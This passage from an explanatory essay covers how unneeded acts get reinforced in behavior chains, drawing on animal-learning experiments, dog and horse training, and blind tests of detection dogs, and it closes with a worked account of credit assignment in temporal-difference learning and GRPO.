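At both moments, the unneeded touch gets three-quarters as much strengthening as the press on C. It also gets more than the needed press on B, because the touch comes later. The blue light partly offsets this by reinforcing B directly. These numbers are only a rough guide, since they come from pigeons pecking a key and are calculated as if every act were equally large, whereas Killeen found that longer or more complicated responses take up more memory.

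Killeen also checked the model against Catania's results. When food required four pecks on key A, almost 90% of the birds' pecks were on A. When it required three pecks on B and then one on A, only about 30% were on A, even though food always came right after a peck on A. The model's weights give about 37%. This case is weak evidence for the gradient, because a bird that made only the required pecks would make 25% of them on A. The effect of a peck's position is better evidence, because the order of the required pecks can change without changing the number on each key.

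Reinforcers strengthen other movements besides the act that earned them, but many of these unneeded movements later drop out. Tang, Paixao and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic behaviour restructuring mediates dopamine-dependent credit assignment*, observed how this happens in mice. They fitted the mice with motion sensors and sorted each mouse's natural movements into more than 30 actions. Whenever a mouse performed one chosen action, the equipment used light to stimulate neurons that release dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward. The mouse did not have to go anywhere or touch anything to trigger the stimulation, so the experiment could track the effect on everything it did.

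The mice performed the chosen action more often after only 10 to 15 stimulations. At first, they also performed more of the actions that were similar to it or that tended to occur a few seconds before the stimulation. Mistaken rewards cannot explain this, because the equipment stimulated the wrong action only about once in 98,000 times. As training went on, most of the extra actions declined and the mice concentrated on the chosen one. When a mouse had to perform in sequence two actions that had usually occurred far apart, it refined the action closest to the stimulation first and the earlier one later.

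An unneeded act in a chain can last partly because a well-practiced learner performs its actions in the same order each time. A freely moving mouse varies the order, so an unneeded action often occurs without stimulation, and the chosen action often occurs without the unneeded one. A well-practiced learner at the panel, however, always touches E before it presses C. It never gets food without the touch, so more practice does little to remove the touch. An early part of a chain should be especially slow to improve because it is furthest from the food.

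### The button that did nothing

The pigeons in Catania's experiment had to make the earlier pecks, but *Experimental control of superstitious responding in humans* (Catania and Cutts, 1963) tested people on an act that was never required. Presses on one button earned a reward at unpredictable times, about once every 30 seconds on average. Presses on a second button never earned anything, but many people kept pressing it.

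Suppose someone alternates between the two buttons, pressing one each second. When a reward becomes available, the next press on the working button collects it. The press on the useless button came one second earlier, so the reward strengthens that press too. This is called a "concurrent superstition", in which a reward meant for one response maintains another.

Catania and Cutts then added a changeover delay, which prevented a press on the working button from earning a reward too soon after a press on the other one. This reduced or eliminated the useless presses, which supports the idea that the short gap between the two presses was keeping the habit going. However, the delay also meant that pressing the useless button postponed the reward, which would have given someone who thought both buttons mattered a reason to change their mind.

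*Some Discriminative Functions of An Incidental Stimulus Adventitiously Associated with Reinforcement* (Cuellar, 1972) reviews similar cases in animals. In one, a monkey could pull a chain for food and press a lever to postpone an electric shock. The monkey began to pull the chain and then press the lever as a single routine for avoiding shock, although only the lever affected the shock. In another, a pigeon pecked the panel beside a key before pecking the key. The extra peck lowered the bird's overall rate of pecking, and the habit lasted a long time. This resembles the touch on E, since the bird performed a useless act on its way to a useful one and got less food per minute of work.

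### Acts that fill a wait

Some unneeded acts appear when the learner has to wait. Nevin and Berryman (1963), in *A note on chaining and temporal discrimination*, gave four pigeons two keys. A peck on key A turned it off and lit key B, and a peck on B earned food only if it came more than two seconds after the first peck on A. The birds needed only to peck A once, wait, and peck B, but all four kept pecking the dark key A before moving to B.

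Nevin and Berryman suggested that the extra pecks helped the birds wait. The number of pecks on A varied in much the same way as the time before the bird pecked B, as we would expect if the birds used the pecks to fill the interval. The rule did not require the extra pecks, but they may have been useful to the pigeons because a bird busy with key A cannot peck B too soon. However, one bird spaced its extra pecks evenly, which leaves open how it timed them.

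Chance could decide which act fills the wait, and the act could then persist because birds that stay busy get more food. Cuellar describes several experiments in which animals or people had to space out their responses. Between lever presses, one rat nibbled its tail in much the same way each time. Monkeys jerked their heads and licked, and people pressed extra buttons. Wilson and Keller found that these routines differed from animal to animal and gained steps when the required wait grew longer. The differences between animals fit accidental reinforcement better than the behavior of Timberlake and Lucas's pigeons did, since those pigeons behaved much like one another.

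It can be hard to tell whether such an act is part of a chain or just happens at about the same time. One test is to remove the act that comes after it. *Dynamic Interactions between Induction and Reinforcement in the Organization of Behavior* (2025) describes rats that had learned to lick a water spout and press a lever between deliveries of food. When the lever was removed, licking temporarily fell, although it should have risen if the two acts merely competed for time. Earlier acts in deliberately trained chains also decline when a later act is no longer possible, so the rats had probably learned licking and pressing as a sequence. But the order of the two acts affects the result, and competition between them seems to be stronger when food comes more often.

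### More signals and late clicks

In a chain, every signal that leads toward food can strengthen behavior, as food itself does. Thompson's pigeons got food 60 times per session, and each run also included three changes of key color. These 180 changes could also have reinforced whatever the bird had just done. Signals make it possible to learn a long chain, but they also give unneeded acts more chances to become part of it.

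According to Cuellar, Morse demonstrated in 1955 how unneeded acts can become part of a chain. He alternated two stimuli, and responses could earn food during only one of them. The food stimulus came on regardless of what the animal was doing, and its arrival reinforced behavior during the other stimulus. Animals often started making the food-earning response during that other stimulus too, although it earned nothing. The usual precaution is a delay between the response and the change of stimulus.

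In *Experience that Much Work Produces Many Reinforcers Makes the Sunk Cost Fallacy* (2016), some pigeons pecked at a dark side key during the first link of a chain, although these pecks did nothing. The experimenters then kept the next link from starting while a bird was still pecking the side key. The pecking gradually stopped, and it did not return when they removed the restriction. This suggests that the start of the next link had been reinforcing the useless pecks. As with the changeover delay, though, pecking the side key now delayed the next link, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the lost reinforcement from the effect of this penalty.

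The timing of a signal matters for the same reason. Suppose a trainer wants a dog to put a paw on a mat, but clicks late, after the dog has also turned its head toward her. By Killeen's weights, the head turn gets 25% of the effect and the paw on the mat gets 19%. If the dog has also stepped back off the mat, the paw's share drops to 14%. The click still helps teach the intended act, but it does more to teach what the dog did afterward. These percentages come from pigeons rewarded with grain, and a click might act over a different range, but the order should be the same.

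Cuellar relays a warning from Ferster and Skinner about training pigeons by hand to peck a key. If the trainer rewards a bird as its head moves past the key, the bird often starts to swing its head like a pendulum near the key. This habit can last a long time, and it can take up so much of the bird's time that it never learns to peck quickly.

Longer delays make it harder to predict which act the food will strengthen. In another experiment Cuellar describes, Ferster started with a short delay between a pigeon's response and its food, then gradually extended it to 60 seconds. The birds kept responding at the same rate. Ferster proposed that a bird tends to do the same thing each time in the first one to five seconds after a response, so food can strengthen that act, which then helps to fill the longer wait. If the delay is 60 seconds from the beginning, the bird does many different things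 and food strengthens none of them very often.

A late click does most harm when it is late by about the same amount each time. If the trainer is sometimes early and sometimes late, the accidental effects fall on different acts and tend to cancel out. But if she always clicks just as the dog turns its head, she is rewarding the head turn, whether she knows it or not. This is no longer chance, and the problem is the same as with a badly designed intermediate reward. One of Lazarowski and colleagues' dogs began lifting a paw while it waited for the ball, and it could have picked up the habit either by chance or because the paw lift was consistently rewarded.

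### Raccoons, pigs and coins

Some unneeded acts in a chain have causes other than accidental timing. Keller and Marian Breland trained animals for advertising, television and tourist attractions, and by 1961 they had worked with more than 6,000 animals of 38 species. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes chains that started well and then went wrong.

Keller and Marian Breland taught a raccoon to pick up a coin and drop it into a metal box for food. The raccoon easily learned to pick up the coin but had trouble letting go. It rubbed the coin against the inside of the box, pulled it out again and held it for several seconds before dropping it. When the Brelands required two coins, the raccoon spent seconds or even minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box. The rubbing got worse over time even though it earned no food, and the Brelands gave up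 on the exhibit.

Pigs did something similar with large wooden coins, which they had to carry to a piggy bank. A pig usually had to deposit four or five coins to get food. At first the pigs ran back and forth eagerly, but after some weeks or months, pig after pig began to drop the coin on the way, push it along the ground with its snout, toss it in the air and drop it again. Eventually a pig could take about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, and one became too slow to earn enough food for the day.

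Superstitious chaining might explain why some of the raccoon's rubbing survived, but it does not explain why the rubbing kept growing at the expense of the act that earned the food. The raccoon often rubbed a coin shortly before dropping it in the box, and food followed, so the rubbing could have picked up some accidental reinforcement. But runs with little rubbing led to food sooner, so the delay gradient should have favored them.

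The pigs rooted their coins more when they were hungrier, although the Brelands had first thought that they were not hungry enough to work. The acts also matched the species, since pigs root for food and raccoons rub and wash theirs. If accidental reinforcement had caused the rooting, behavior should have varied more from one pig to the next. The Brelands used the term "instinctive drift" for the gradual shift of learned behavior toward an animal's instinctive ways of getting food.

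The Brelands' chickens provide even stronger evidence against accidental reinforcement. They trained the chickens to pull a loop that swung a small bat at a ball, and a bird got food if the ball reached the back fence. A cage kept the birds away from the ball. When the Brelands removed the cage to take photographs, the chickens chased the ball around the field and pecked at it wildly. The birds had never been able to reach the ball before, so food could not have followed this behavior by accident.

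But food had often followed the sight of a moving ball, as it had followed the coins. Stimulus substitution, in which an animal treats a signal for food like food, fits these cases better than it fits most of the pigeons that got free food. If stimulus substitution is the explanation, the pairing with food that makes a token useful as a conditioned reinforcer may also make a pig root it. Steele points out the resemblance to Staddon and Simmelhag's Bird 49, which suddenly stopped a behavior that had regularly come before food and pecked at the wall instead.

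The Brelands' evidence is informal. They selected a few examples from many failures, ran no controlled comparisons, and rarely say how many animals had a problem. In one case where they do, about 20% of chickens failed a task that required pecking a toy capsule off a slide. These birds dragged the capsules into the cage and pounded them on the floor, although most of the others learned the task without trouble. Drift is therefore not inevitable, even among animals of the same species with the same training.

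One of the Brelands' exhibits may combine accident and instinct. They wanted a chicken to stand on a platform for 12 to 15 seconds and then get food. While waiting, more than half of the chickens began scratching vigorously at the platform, and about another quarter developed other habits, such as pecking at spots. Chickens naturally scratch the ground for food, which explains the scratching, but chance may have influenced the less common habits. The Brelands acknowledged that Skinner's theory might also explain the scratching. They kept it in the act and added a four-note tune, so that the chicken seemed to turn on a jukebox and dance. A bird could scratch more than 10,000 times in a working day of about three hours, although it only had to stand on the platform.

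## How do animal trainers find and remove unneeded acts?

The Brelands kept their chicken's scratching because it made a good show, but most trainers who notice an extra act want to get rid of it. The act seldom fades on its own, because food still comes at the end of every run that includes it. If a trainer withholds the food because the learner touched E, the four correct presses in that run also go unrewarded.

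### Why extra acts last

An act that has been rewarded only occasionally can persist for a long time without reward. A dog that has always received a treat for raising a paw meets something new the first time no treat comes. But a dog that has received one only a quarter of the time will go ten paw raises in a row without a treat about 6% of the time by chance (0.75¹⁰), so even ten failures are weak evidence that the treats have stopped. Accidental rewards are usually occasional because they depend on coincidence.

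This persistence is easy to exaggerate. Two guinea pigs at a training camp described by the biologist and animal trainer Roger Abrantes lost their extra acts in a morning. In ethology.eu's *Warning—You May Be Teaching Your Pet to Be Superstitious*, Abrantes warns that superstitious behavior is extremely resistant to extinction and mentions pigeons that repeated an act up to 10,000 times without food. That number comes from a single bird of Skinner's, which had been hopping for food for many hours.

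*Persistence and resistance to extinction in the domestic dog* (Hall, 2017) applies behavioral momentum theory to dog training. The theory measures a behavior's strength by how well it resists disruption, such as extinction. It also predicts that all the rewards an animal gets in a setting, even those for doing something else, make its behavior there more persistent. A trainer who generously rewards a better behavior in the same room may therefore see less of the unwanted one but find it harder to eliminate.

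An extinguished act can also return when the setting changes, which psychologists call renewal. In one experiment in *Renewal of spatial response distributions in rats*, six rats learned to press levers for food in one setting and then spent six sessions in another, where pressing produced no food. By the last session, most pressed less than once a minute. All six pressed more when they returned to the original setting, still without food, but the increase soon faded.

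Resurgence is the return of an old behavior when the rewards for a newer one get worse. *The Effects of Quality of Reinforcement on the Resurgence of Responding* cites clinical research in which problem behavior returned up to 76% of the times therapists began rewarding a better behavior less often. Renewal and resurgence can combine. *Additivity of resurgence and spontaneous recovery* describes an experiment by Ritchey and colleagues in which adults pressed buttons on a screen for points. Some went back to the original setting, some stopped earning points for the newer response, and some experienced both changes. In the group that experienced both, the return of the old response was larger than the two separate effects added together.

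Suppose a dog has learned to greet people politely in the kitchen, with a treat each time. When a visitor without treats comes to the front door, both the place and the reward have changed. The training covered neither change, though the owner may conclude that it failed. *Contingency discrimination training and resurgence* (Shahan, Hiltz and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier experiments reduced resurgence by alternating sessions in which the newer behavior was rewarded with sessions in which it was not. The owner could try something similar by practicing some greetings without treats before the visitor arrives.

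### Extinguishing one link of a chain

A trainer might try to extinguish only the extra act and leave the rest of the chain alone. In *Extinction of chained instrumental behaviors*, Thrailkill and Bouton (2015) tested how extinguishing one act affects a neighboring act in the chain. They taught rats a chain of two acts. In one version, a light came on near a lever, and pressing the lever about four times turned on a second light near a hanging pull. About four tugs on the pull then earned a food pellet.

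For the next four sessions, Thrailkill and Bouton presented the second light by itself, 30 times a session, and gave no food. Two groups of rats could still tug the pull, one with the lever present and one without it. A third group saw the light with neither device present. A control group stayed out of the box. Thrailkill and Bouton then turned on the first light again and counted lever presses. The rats that had tugged without reward generally pressed less than the others. Seeing the light without being able to tug had no clear effect, although the third group had seen it for longer in total.

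The simplest account of a chain, in which the second light reinforces the press because the light leads to food, does not easily explain this. Seeing the light 120 times without food should have made it a weaker reinforcer, and so reduced pressing. Thrailkill and Bouton propose that the rats had connected the two acts directly, and that learning to hold back the second act also suppressed the first. But the difference between the groups was not clear-cut. Over the whole test, the rats that could tug but had no lever did not differ significantly from the light-only rats, although their pressing fell faster.

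A second experiment ruled out general frustration as the cause. Thirty-two rats each learned two chains that ended in the same food, and half of the rats then underwent extinction of the final act of one chain. They pressed less on the lever that belonged to that chain, but their pressing on the other lever did not differ significantly from that of untreated rats. Thrailkill and Bouton had earlier found that extinction of the first act also weakened the second.

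If the touch on E has become a real link in the chain, extinguishing it may also weaken the presses on B and C. The trainer will probably have to strengthen those presses again.

The correction also has to work in the full chain. *Renewal in a heterogeneous behavior chain* reports that after rats' second act was extinguished on its own, it returned when they reached it through the first act, as they had in training. Separately extinguishing the first act prevented this, but a trainer can hardly extinguish the press on B, which the learner needs. It is safer to correct the touch under the blue light and then keep correcting it in runs that start from red.

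Changing the room might not help much either. Trott's University of Vermont thesis summarizes experiments in which the physical setting directly affected the first act of a chain, while the second seemed to depend only on how much of the first act came before it. So as long as the learner still presses A and B, it may well touch E in any room.

### How to find the extra act

To spot an extra act, trainers need to know what the performance should look like without it. Many therefore write down the target behavior before they start, including where it begins and ends. For example, "press C within two seconds of the blue light, touching nothing else" rules out the touch on E, while "get from B to C" allows it.

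Video helps because trainers often misjudge their own timing. A trainer writing for Fenzi Dog Sports Academy taught her dog Dawson to walk around a cone. She clicked as he came around it, but later realized she had begun clicking when his head turned toward her. Dawson now looks up at her whenever he reaches where she is standing, even when he knows he should keep going. A trainer can pause the video at the click and write down what the animal is doing, which might not be what she remembers rewarding.

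Logging times and extra movements can reveal an unneeded act that looks like part of the task. If the learner takes one second to get from A to B and from C to D, but two from B to C, it is probably doing something extra between B and C. Thrailkill and Bouton also compared how often a rat responded during a signal with how often it responded in the 30 seconds before the chain began. The same comparison works for extra acts. If a rat touches E six times a minute both while it waits and during the run, it may just touch E often, whether or not the chain is running.

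Researchers who study free rewards have used another measure, contingency strength, which is positive when a reward is more likely after an act than at other times. Ingvarsson and Fernandez describe a study by Rey and colleagues in which college students received rewards at unpredictable times, regardless of what they did. Three of the nine students temporarily responded more, but the increase did not recur when the researchers repeated the condition. The overall contingency strength was −0.55, so rewards were less likely after the response than at other times. This measure works best for an act that the learner does only some of the time, because if the learner touches E on every run, there are no runs without the touch to compare.

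The trainer can then test one link alone. If she starts a run at the blue light and the learner still touches E, the light is enough to set off the touch. If the touch disappears, the learner probably needs to press B first. Changing the cues can also show whether the animal knows the sequence or just follows the signals. On about every tenth trial, Thrailkill and Bouton let a rat finish the first act of one of its two chains and then turned on the lights for both second acts. The rats usually chose the act that belonged to the chain they had started, so they had learned more than "go to the light." Boren and Devine's monkey that followed the lights would have failed this test.

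Alexandra Kurland, who trains horses with a clicker, checks for unneeded acts as part of her lessons. Her method, loopy training, uses a short loop of cue, act, click, food and return to a position where the animal is ready for the next cue. The trainer repeats the loop until it contains nothing extra, and only then makes the task harder or adds another step. If a horse touches a target and then nudges the trainer's pocket before the next cue, the loop is not clean, even if every touch was perfect. A trainer who scored only the touches would miss the nudge and build it into a longer chain.

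Loopy training comes from practice, not from controlled experiments, so it is hard to say how much better it works than ordinary careful training. But it fits the findings from the monkey and pigeon experiments about short gaps between acts and reinforcers. An extra act is also easier to fix in a five-second cycle than in a two-minute routine.

### Blind tests of detection dogs

Animals sometimes follow cues that the trainer doesn't know she is giving. The best-known case is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from the people around him. IAABC Foundation Journal's *How the Clever Hans Effect Leads to Errors in Canine Scent Detection* recounts that Hans failed unless he could see the face of someone who knew the answer. Oskar Pfungst, the psychologist who discovered this, could not stop giving the horse cues even after he knew about them.

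Training a detection dog can easily produce the same problem. A handler who knows where the drugs are may slow down near them, and a dog that sits when the handler slows down will get its ball. During training, the smell and the slowing go together, so nobody can tell which one the dog is using. Blind testing separates the two cues because the handler does not know where the target is. In a single-blind test, an observer still knows the location, while in a double-blind test, nobody watching the dog does.

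Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer (2011), in *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes*, gave handlers false information. Eighteen teams trained to find drugs, explosives or both each completed two sets of four short searches. None of the searches contained a target scent, so every alert was wrong. In each set, one search had nothing added, one had a paper that supposedly marked a scent's location, one had hidden food and toys to attract the dog, and one had the paper in the same place as the food or toys.

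The handlers reported 225 alerts in 144 searches, about 1.6 per search. Searches with no alerts were more common when there was no paper. When there was paper, handlers reported more alerts at the marked place than elsewhere. According to a passage reprinted in Drug Policy Facts' *Drug Detection Dogs*, the paper also affected the location of alerts more than the hidden sausage and tennis balls did.

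The average number of alerts in this experiment did not differ between the four kinds of search, so the clearest effect was on where the alerts were, although people often describe the experiment as showing that handlers' beliefs cause more false alerts. We also can't infer from it how well these teams find real drugs.

A bigger dispute is over whether the dogs or the handlers made the mistakes. DeChant, Ford and Hall (2020), in *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior*, point out that the handlers reported the alerts and that Lit and colleagues did not directly observe what the dogs did. A dog might have sat down at the paper because its handler hesitated there, or it might have sniffed the spot and moved on while the handler saw an alert because he expected one. Trainers would need to retrain the dog in the first case and the handler in the second.

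DeChant and colleagues then ran a test closer to ordinary work, with 20 professional teams and 39 that competed in scent sports. Each team searched three areas, with one target in each of the first two and none in the third. About half the handlers knew there were exactly two targets and that one area was empty, and the rest did not know how many targets there were. In the empty area, 40% of professional teams and 51% of sport teams gave a false alert, with no significant difference between handlers who knew the number of targets and those who didn't.

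The handlers' knowledge did change how teams searched. Sport teams whose handlers lacked the information searched the empty area for 69 seconds longer, and their dogs looked back at the handler about three times as often. In a second experiment, the judge knew where the target was, and teams were about equally accurate whether the judge watched them or faced a wall.

These results don't refute Lit and colleagues. Knowing that one of three rooms is empty is a much weaker suggestion than a piece of paper marking a particular spot. Many teams had also missed a target earlier, so even the informed handlers could not always work out which room was empty. Both groups of handlers later reported about the same expectation of finding something there. The judge was a researcher who knew about accidental cues, and a less careful judge might have affected the dogs more. But some false alerts clearly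 have a source other than the handler's expectation. Of the eight informed sport handlers who had found both targets, two called an alert in the last room, although they had every reason to know it was empty.

Among the sport teams, false alerts came about 20 seconds later in a search than correct ones. DeChant and colleagues suggest that a dog that has found nothing for a while may try alerting to get its reward. Blank searches are a useful part of a test because a trainer who always hides a target will never see this problem. Testing each dog with its usual handler also makes sense. Handlers in *Insights from the field* stressed that the same dog may work differently for another person, and the dog may have learned cues that only its own handler gives.

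### How to remove it

The quickest response to an extra act is to signal the error as soon as it happens. On the panel, the lights could go off for a second whenever the learner touches E. The signal then comes between the touch and the press on C, as the timeout did for Boren and Devine's monkeys. Dog trainers often use a particular word for this. The word must be timed as precisely as a click, because a late one marks the next correct act as an error.

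The trainer can also restart the chain, so that touching E turns the light from blue back to red and the learner has to press A, B, C and D before it eats. By Killeen's weights, the touch then gets about 8% of the food's effect instead of 14%, provided the learner doesn't touch E on the second attempt. Returning to red is also a setback, because red is further from food than blue. But if the learner makes the same mistake every time and then always succeeds on the second attempt, the restart may become part of a longer chain. Restarting also gives the learner extra practice on A and B, where it wasn't making mistakes.

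A required delay prevents the reward from closely following the unwanted act. Catania and Cutts used one to stop people pressing a useless button. Ingvarsson and Fernandez report that therapists did something similar in the rare cases where rewards delivered on a timer seemed to strengthen problem behavior by accident. The therapists withheld a scheduled reward if the behavior had occurred in the last few seconds, and the effect quickly reversed. As with the changeover delay, the penalty itself may explain the improvement, though this hardly matters to a therapist who just wants the behavior to stop.

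Delay alone is much less effective at removing an act if the reward really depends on that act. *Dynamic Interactions between Induction and Reinforcement in the Organization of Behavior* describes rats that had to lick a spout 20 times to get food, which came 30 seconds after the twentieth lick. They ended up licking about 40 times a minute, compared with about 10 for control rats that got food at the same times regardless of their licking. A trainer who inserts a pause should therefore make sure that the unwanted act doesn't start the countdown to food.

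Another remedy is to reinforce only clean performances. A run that includes the touch then earns no food, but if the trainer begins too soon, the learner may give up the whole chain. A learner that touches E on 95% of runs will go through 19 unrewarded runs, on average, before the first rewarded one. The trainer needs an easier version that the learner can usually get right, perhaps starting at the blue light with E covered. Once most attempts are clean, she can uncover E and add the earlier presses back.

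Retraining the faulty link alone gives the learner many correct repetitions in a short time, and the right act is rewarded without the extra act before it. But the rat experiments suggest that the old act may return when the learner goes back to the full chain. The trainer should watch the first complete runs closely and save some of the best rewards for them.

If the old version is well established, trainers sometimes abandon its cue and rebuild the behavior under a new one. A dog that has raised a paw the thousand times it has heard "down" may do better with an unfamiliar word, since that word has never come before a paw raise. The extinction experiments give this some support, because they show that learned acts depend heavily on the situation. They also suggest that the old word may still produce the old version, so everyone in the household has to stop using it. If the paw raise depends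 on the movement just before it, the trainer may also have to change that movement, for instance by teaching "down" from a sit instead of a stand.

### The dog that jumps up and then sits

Rewarding a dog for sitting can also maintain unwanted jumping, a common complaint among dog owners. A dog jumps up when its owner comes home. The owner says "sit," the dog sits, and the owner gives it a treat. After a few weeks, the dog jumps up, sits without being asked and waits for the treat. The owner thinks the treat is for sitting, but the dog has learned to jump and then sit.

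The owner says "sit" because the dog jumped, so jumping reliably produces the cue for an act that earns food. The word "sit" has become a conditioned reinforcer, and the owner delivers it straight after the jump. Chance has little to do with this, so it is much closer to a badly designed intermediate reward than to superstition. Making the dog sit for longer before it gets the treat is a poor solution because the jump, though now further from the food, still makes the food available, as the licks did for the rats.

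The owner would do better to ask the dog to sit before it jumps, while it is still a few steps away, and to give the treat there. If the dog jumps anyway, the owner says nothing, steps back, waits for a few calm seconds and then starts the greeting again. A greeting without a jump might bring a treat in two seconds, and a jump might delay it by ten. The word "sit" no longer comes straight after a jump, so it stops reinforcing jumping.

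Many dogs also jump up to greet people, and a guest who laughs and pets the dog rewards the jump directly. The owner could watch how the dog greets people who have never asked it to sit or given it treats. If it jumps on them just as much, the chain of jump, "sit" and treat is at most part of the explanation, and the guests need instructions too.

Therapists can create the same kind of chain when they correct mistakes. Suppose a child is asked to point to a red card but points to a blue one. The therapist shows the right answer, the child copies it, and the child gets praise and a snack. If copying earns the same reward as answering without help, the child can point anywhere and wait to be corrected. Therapists therefore often save the best reward for answers given without help, and repeat a missed question after a short gap or a few other questions. The delay separates the error from the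 reward, and the better reward gives the child a reason to answer correctly the first time.

### The guinea pig that looked at its trainer

At Abrantes's camp, trainers were teaching guinea pigs to find a tin with a particular scent and put a paw on it. One animal put its paw on the right tin but also kept swinging its head toward the trainer. Abrantes explains that the trainer had given the reinforcers, food and the Danish word "dygtig" (roughly "clever"), when the guinea pig swung its head, not when it placed its paw. A second guinea pig walked over the tin if its reward did not come right away.

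Abrantes calls both behaviors superstitious. The head swing may have begun as an accident, but if the trainer was always late, the reward followed it every time, just as a late click follows a dog's head turn. The second animal may have walked over the tin to fill the wait, or to try something new when its usual attempt didn't earn a reward.

The next day, the trainers focused on delivering the word and the food at the right moment. In ethology.eu's *How to Correct Superstitious Behavior*, Abrantes reports that both animals seemed to have got it right by the end of the morning. That afternoon, one of them passed a double-blind scent test with its team. The account is informal and covers only two animals, with no comparison group or counts of head swings. The blind test is good evidence that the guinea pig found the scent without help from its trainer, but it doesn't show that the head swinging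 had stopped, since an animal can swing its head and still find the right tin.

Better timing may not have been enough if the food kept coming from the trainer's direction. A guinea pig that hears "dygtig" with its paw on the tin will still turn toward the trainer to eat, so food still follows the turn. When Dawson's trainer clicked earlier, before his head came up, he moved faster around the cone but kept looking at her. She then clicked only when he was looking elsewhere and threw the treat away from herself. He looked at her less, though the habit did not disappear. She was still clicking early when she changed where the treat landed, so we can't be sure how much each change contributed, but putting food where the animal should be looking is easy to try.

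### Is the act worth removing?

The Fenzi trainer had a client whose dog, Kya, raised a paw every time she lay down. The client thought it was cute and left it alone. This is reasonable for a pet because a raised paw does no harm and correction has downsides for the animal. But a bomb-detection dog that paws at what it finds could set off a bomb.

Extinction is often unpleasant. When an expected reward fails to come, animals may at first repeat the act harder and more often, and some become agitated or aggressive. In therapy, even a brief return of self-injury or hitting can hurt the client or a caregiver, so Shahan and colleagues looked at ways to shorten the periods without reward. Timeouts are unpleasant too, since they take away food or company that the animal wants. A one-second timeout was enough to help Boren and Devine's monkeys, so a trainer would need a good reason to use a long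 one.

People can sometimes reduce an unwanted behavior while still rewarding it. Ingvarsson and Fernandez describe an experiment by Lomas and colleagues with three boys whose problem behavior got them out of lessons. The therapists still gave a 20-second break each time the behavior occurred, but also gave each boy a favorite food and brief praise every 15 seconds, whatever he was doing. All three boys showed less problem behavior and cooperated more with their lessons.

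## How does a learning algorithm credit an action that did nothing?

A reinforcement-learning agent can learn to touch E even though it has no instinct to root for food and no trainer who clicks late. The programmer has to choose a credit-assignment rule, which estimates how much each earlier action contributed to a later reward. No rule can do this perfectly after a few runs. The common rules differ in how much credit they accidentally give the touch and in whether later training removes that credit.

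### Value moves back one light at a time

Temporal-difference learning stores an estimated value V(s) for each state and corrects it after every step. If the agent goes from state s to state s′ and receives reward r, the temporal-difference error is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The program then adds αδ to V(s), where α is a step size between 0 and 1. *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics* (2021) solves the average, continuous-time version of this rule exactly. While the policy stays fixed, the estimates approach the true values from any starting point, so early mistakes fade.

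Touching E leaves the light blue, so the error is γV(blue) − V(blue), which is zero or slightly negative, like the advantage of the touch calculated earlier. The touch gets no credit even if food follows it on every run, because it brings the agent no closer to food.

This protection depends on how states are defined. An agent that sees the panel through a camera may have one estimate for "blue light" and another for "blue light, arm on E". If its first few runs through the second state happen to end in food, that estimate will be too high for a while, and moving the arm to E will produce a positive error.

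One-step learning is also slow. If all the estimates start at zero, the first food raises only the value of the white light, and the agent needs four successful runs before the value of the red light changes at all. Programmers often speed this up with eligibility traces. Each action gets a trace, e, which increases by 1 when the agent takes that action and shrinks at every later step:

e ← γλe

After each error, the algorithm changes the estimate for every recent action by αδe. The trace decay, λ, sets how far back the credit reaches. At λ = 0, only the latest action gets credit. When λ and γ are both 1, every action in the run gets full credit.

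Suppose γ is 1 and λ is 0.9, and the agent presses A and B, touches E, and then presses C and D. When the food arrives, the press on D has a trace of 1, C has 0.9, the touch on E has 0.81, B, three steps before D, has 0.9³ = 0.729, and A has 0.656. The touch gets more credit than the needed press on B because it came later, as with the delay gradient in animals.

Actions receive most of this credit early in training. Once the agent's values correctly predict the food, the prediction error at the food is close to zero, so there is little credit left to assign. The first few successes therefore have the most influence, and they are also when coincidences are hardest to rule out.

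### Eight attempts, two successes

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. A common design gives each action a number called a logit, θ, and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

π(a) = exp(θₐ) / Σ exp(θ_b)

After the agent takes an action with advantage A, the program raises that action's logit by ηA(1 − π), where η is the step size and π is the action's current probability. It lowers every other action's logit by ηA times its own probability. If A is negative, the logit of the action taken falls and the others rise.

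The advantage can come from a temporal-difference error, which would give the touch little or nothing. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, is the group-scoring method mentioned earlier, which gives every action in an attempt the same score. For attempt i, the score is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose the agent makes eight attempts at the panel. Two succeed and earn 1, and the other six earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each success scores about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The agent touches E on 20% of attempts, and touching it doesn't affect success.

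We can treat the touch as a single yes-or-no choice with one logit, log(0.2/0.8) = −1.39. Let xᵢ be 1 if attempt i contains the touch and 0 if it does not. With p as the probability of touching, one update changes the logit by

(η/8) Σ Aᵢ(xᵢ − p)

The eight scores add up to zero, so p cancels out and only the scores of attempts with a touch affect the update. If by chance both successes contain the touch and no failure does, a step size of 1 raises the logit by 2 × 1.73 / 8 = 0.43, to −0.95. The probability of touching then rises from 0.20 to about 0.28.

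That coincidence happens in only about 1% of such groups. The table compares it with the most common results:

| Touches in the 2 successes | Touches in the 6 failures | Chance | Change in logit | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1.0% | +0.43 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0 | 8.4% | +0.22 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 1 | 12.6% | +0.14 | 0.22 |
| 0 | 0 | 16.8% | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 1 | 25.2% | −0.07 | 0.19 |
| 0 | 2 | 15.7% | −0.14 | 0.18 |

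Across all possible results, the logit rises in 33% of groups, falls in 48% and does not change in the rest. The rises are larger on average, however, and the expected change is exactly zero. On average, the two successes contain 0.4 touches weighted +1.73 each, and the six failures contain 1.2 touches weighted −0.58 each. The totals are +0.69 and −0.69.

Several methods related to GRPO also neither consistently reinforce nor consistently discourage an action that is unrelated to reward. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) lists DAPO, GSPO and CISPO among the methods that, like GRPO, subtract the group's average reward. Another method, RLOO, compares each attempt with the average of the others, which is equivalent up to a constant factor.

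### Drift

The probability of the touch can change from 20% even though the expected change is zero, because each update moves the logit a little up or down at random and these moves accumulate. The equivalent process in biology is genetic drift, in which a gene that neither helps nor harms can become common in a population by luck.

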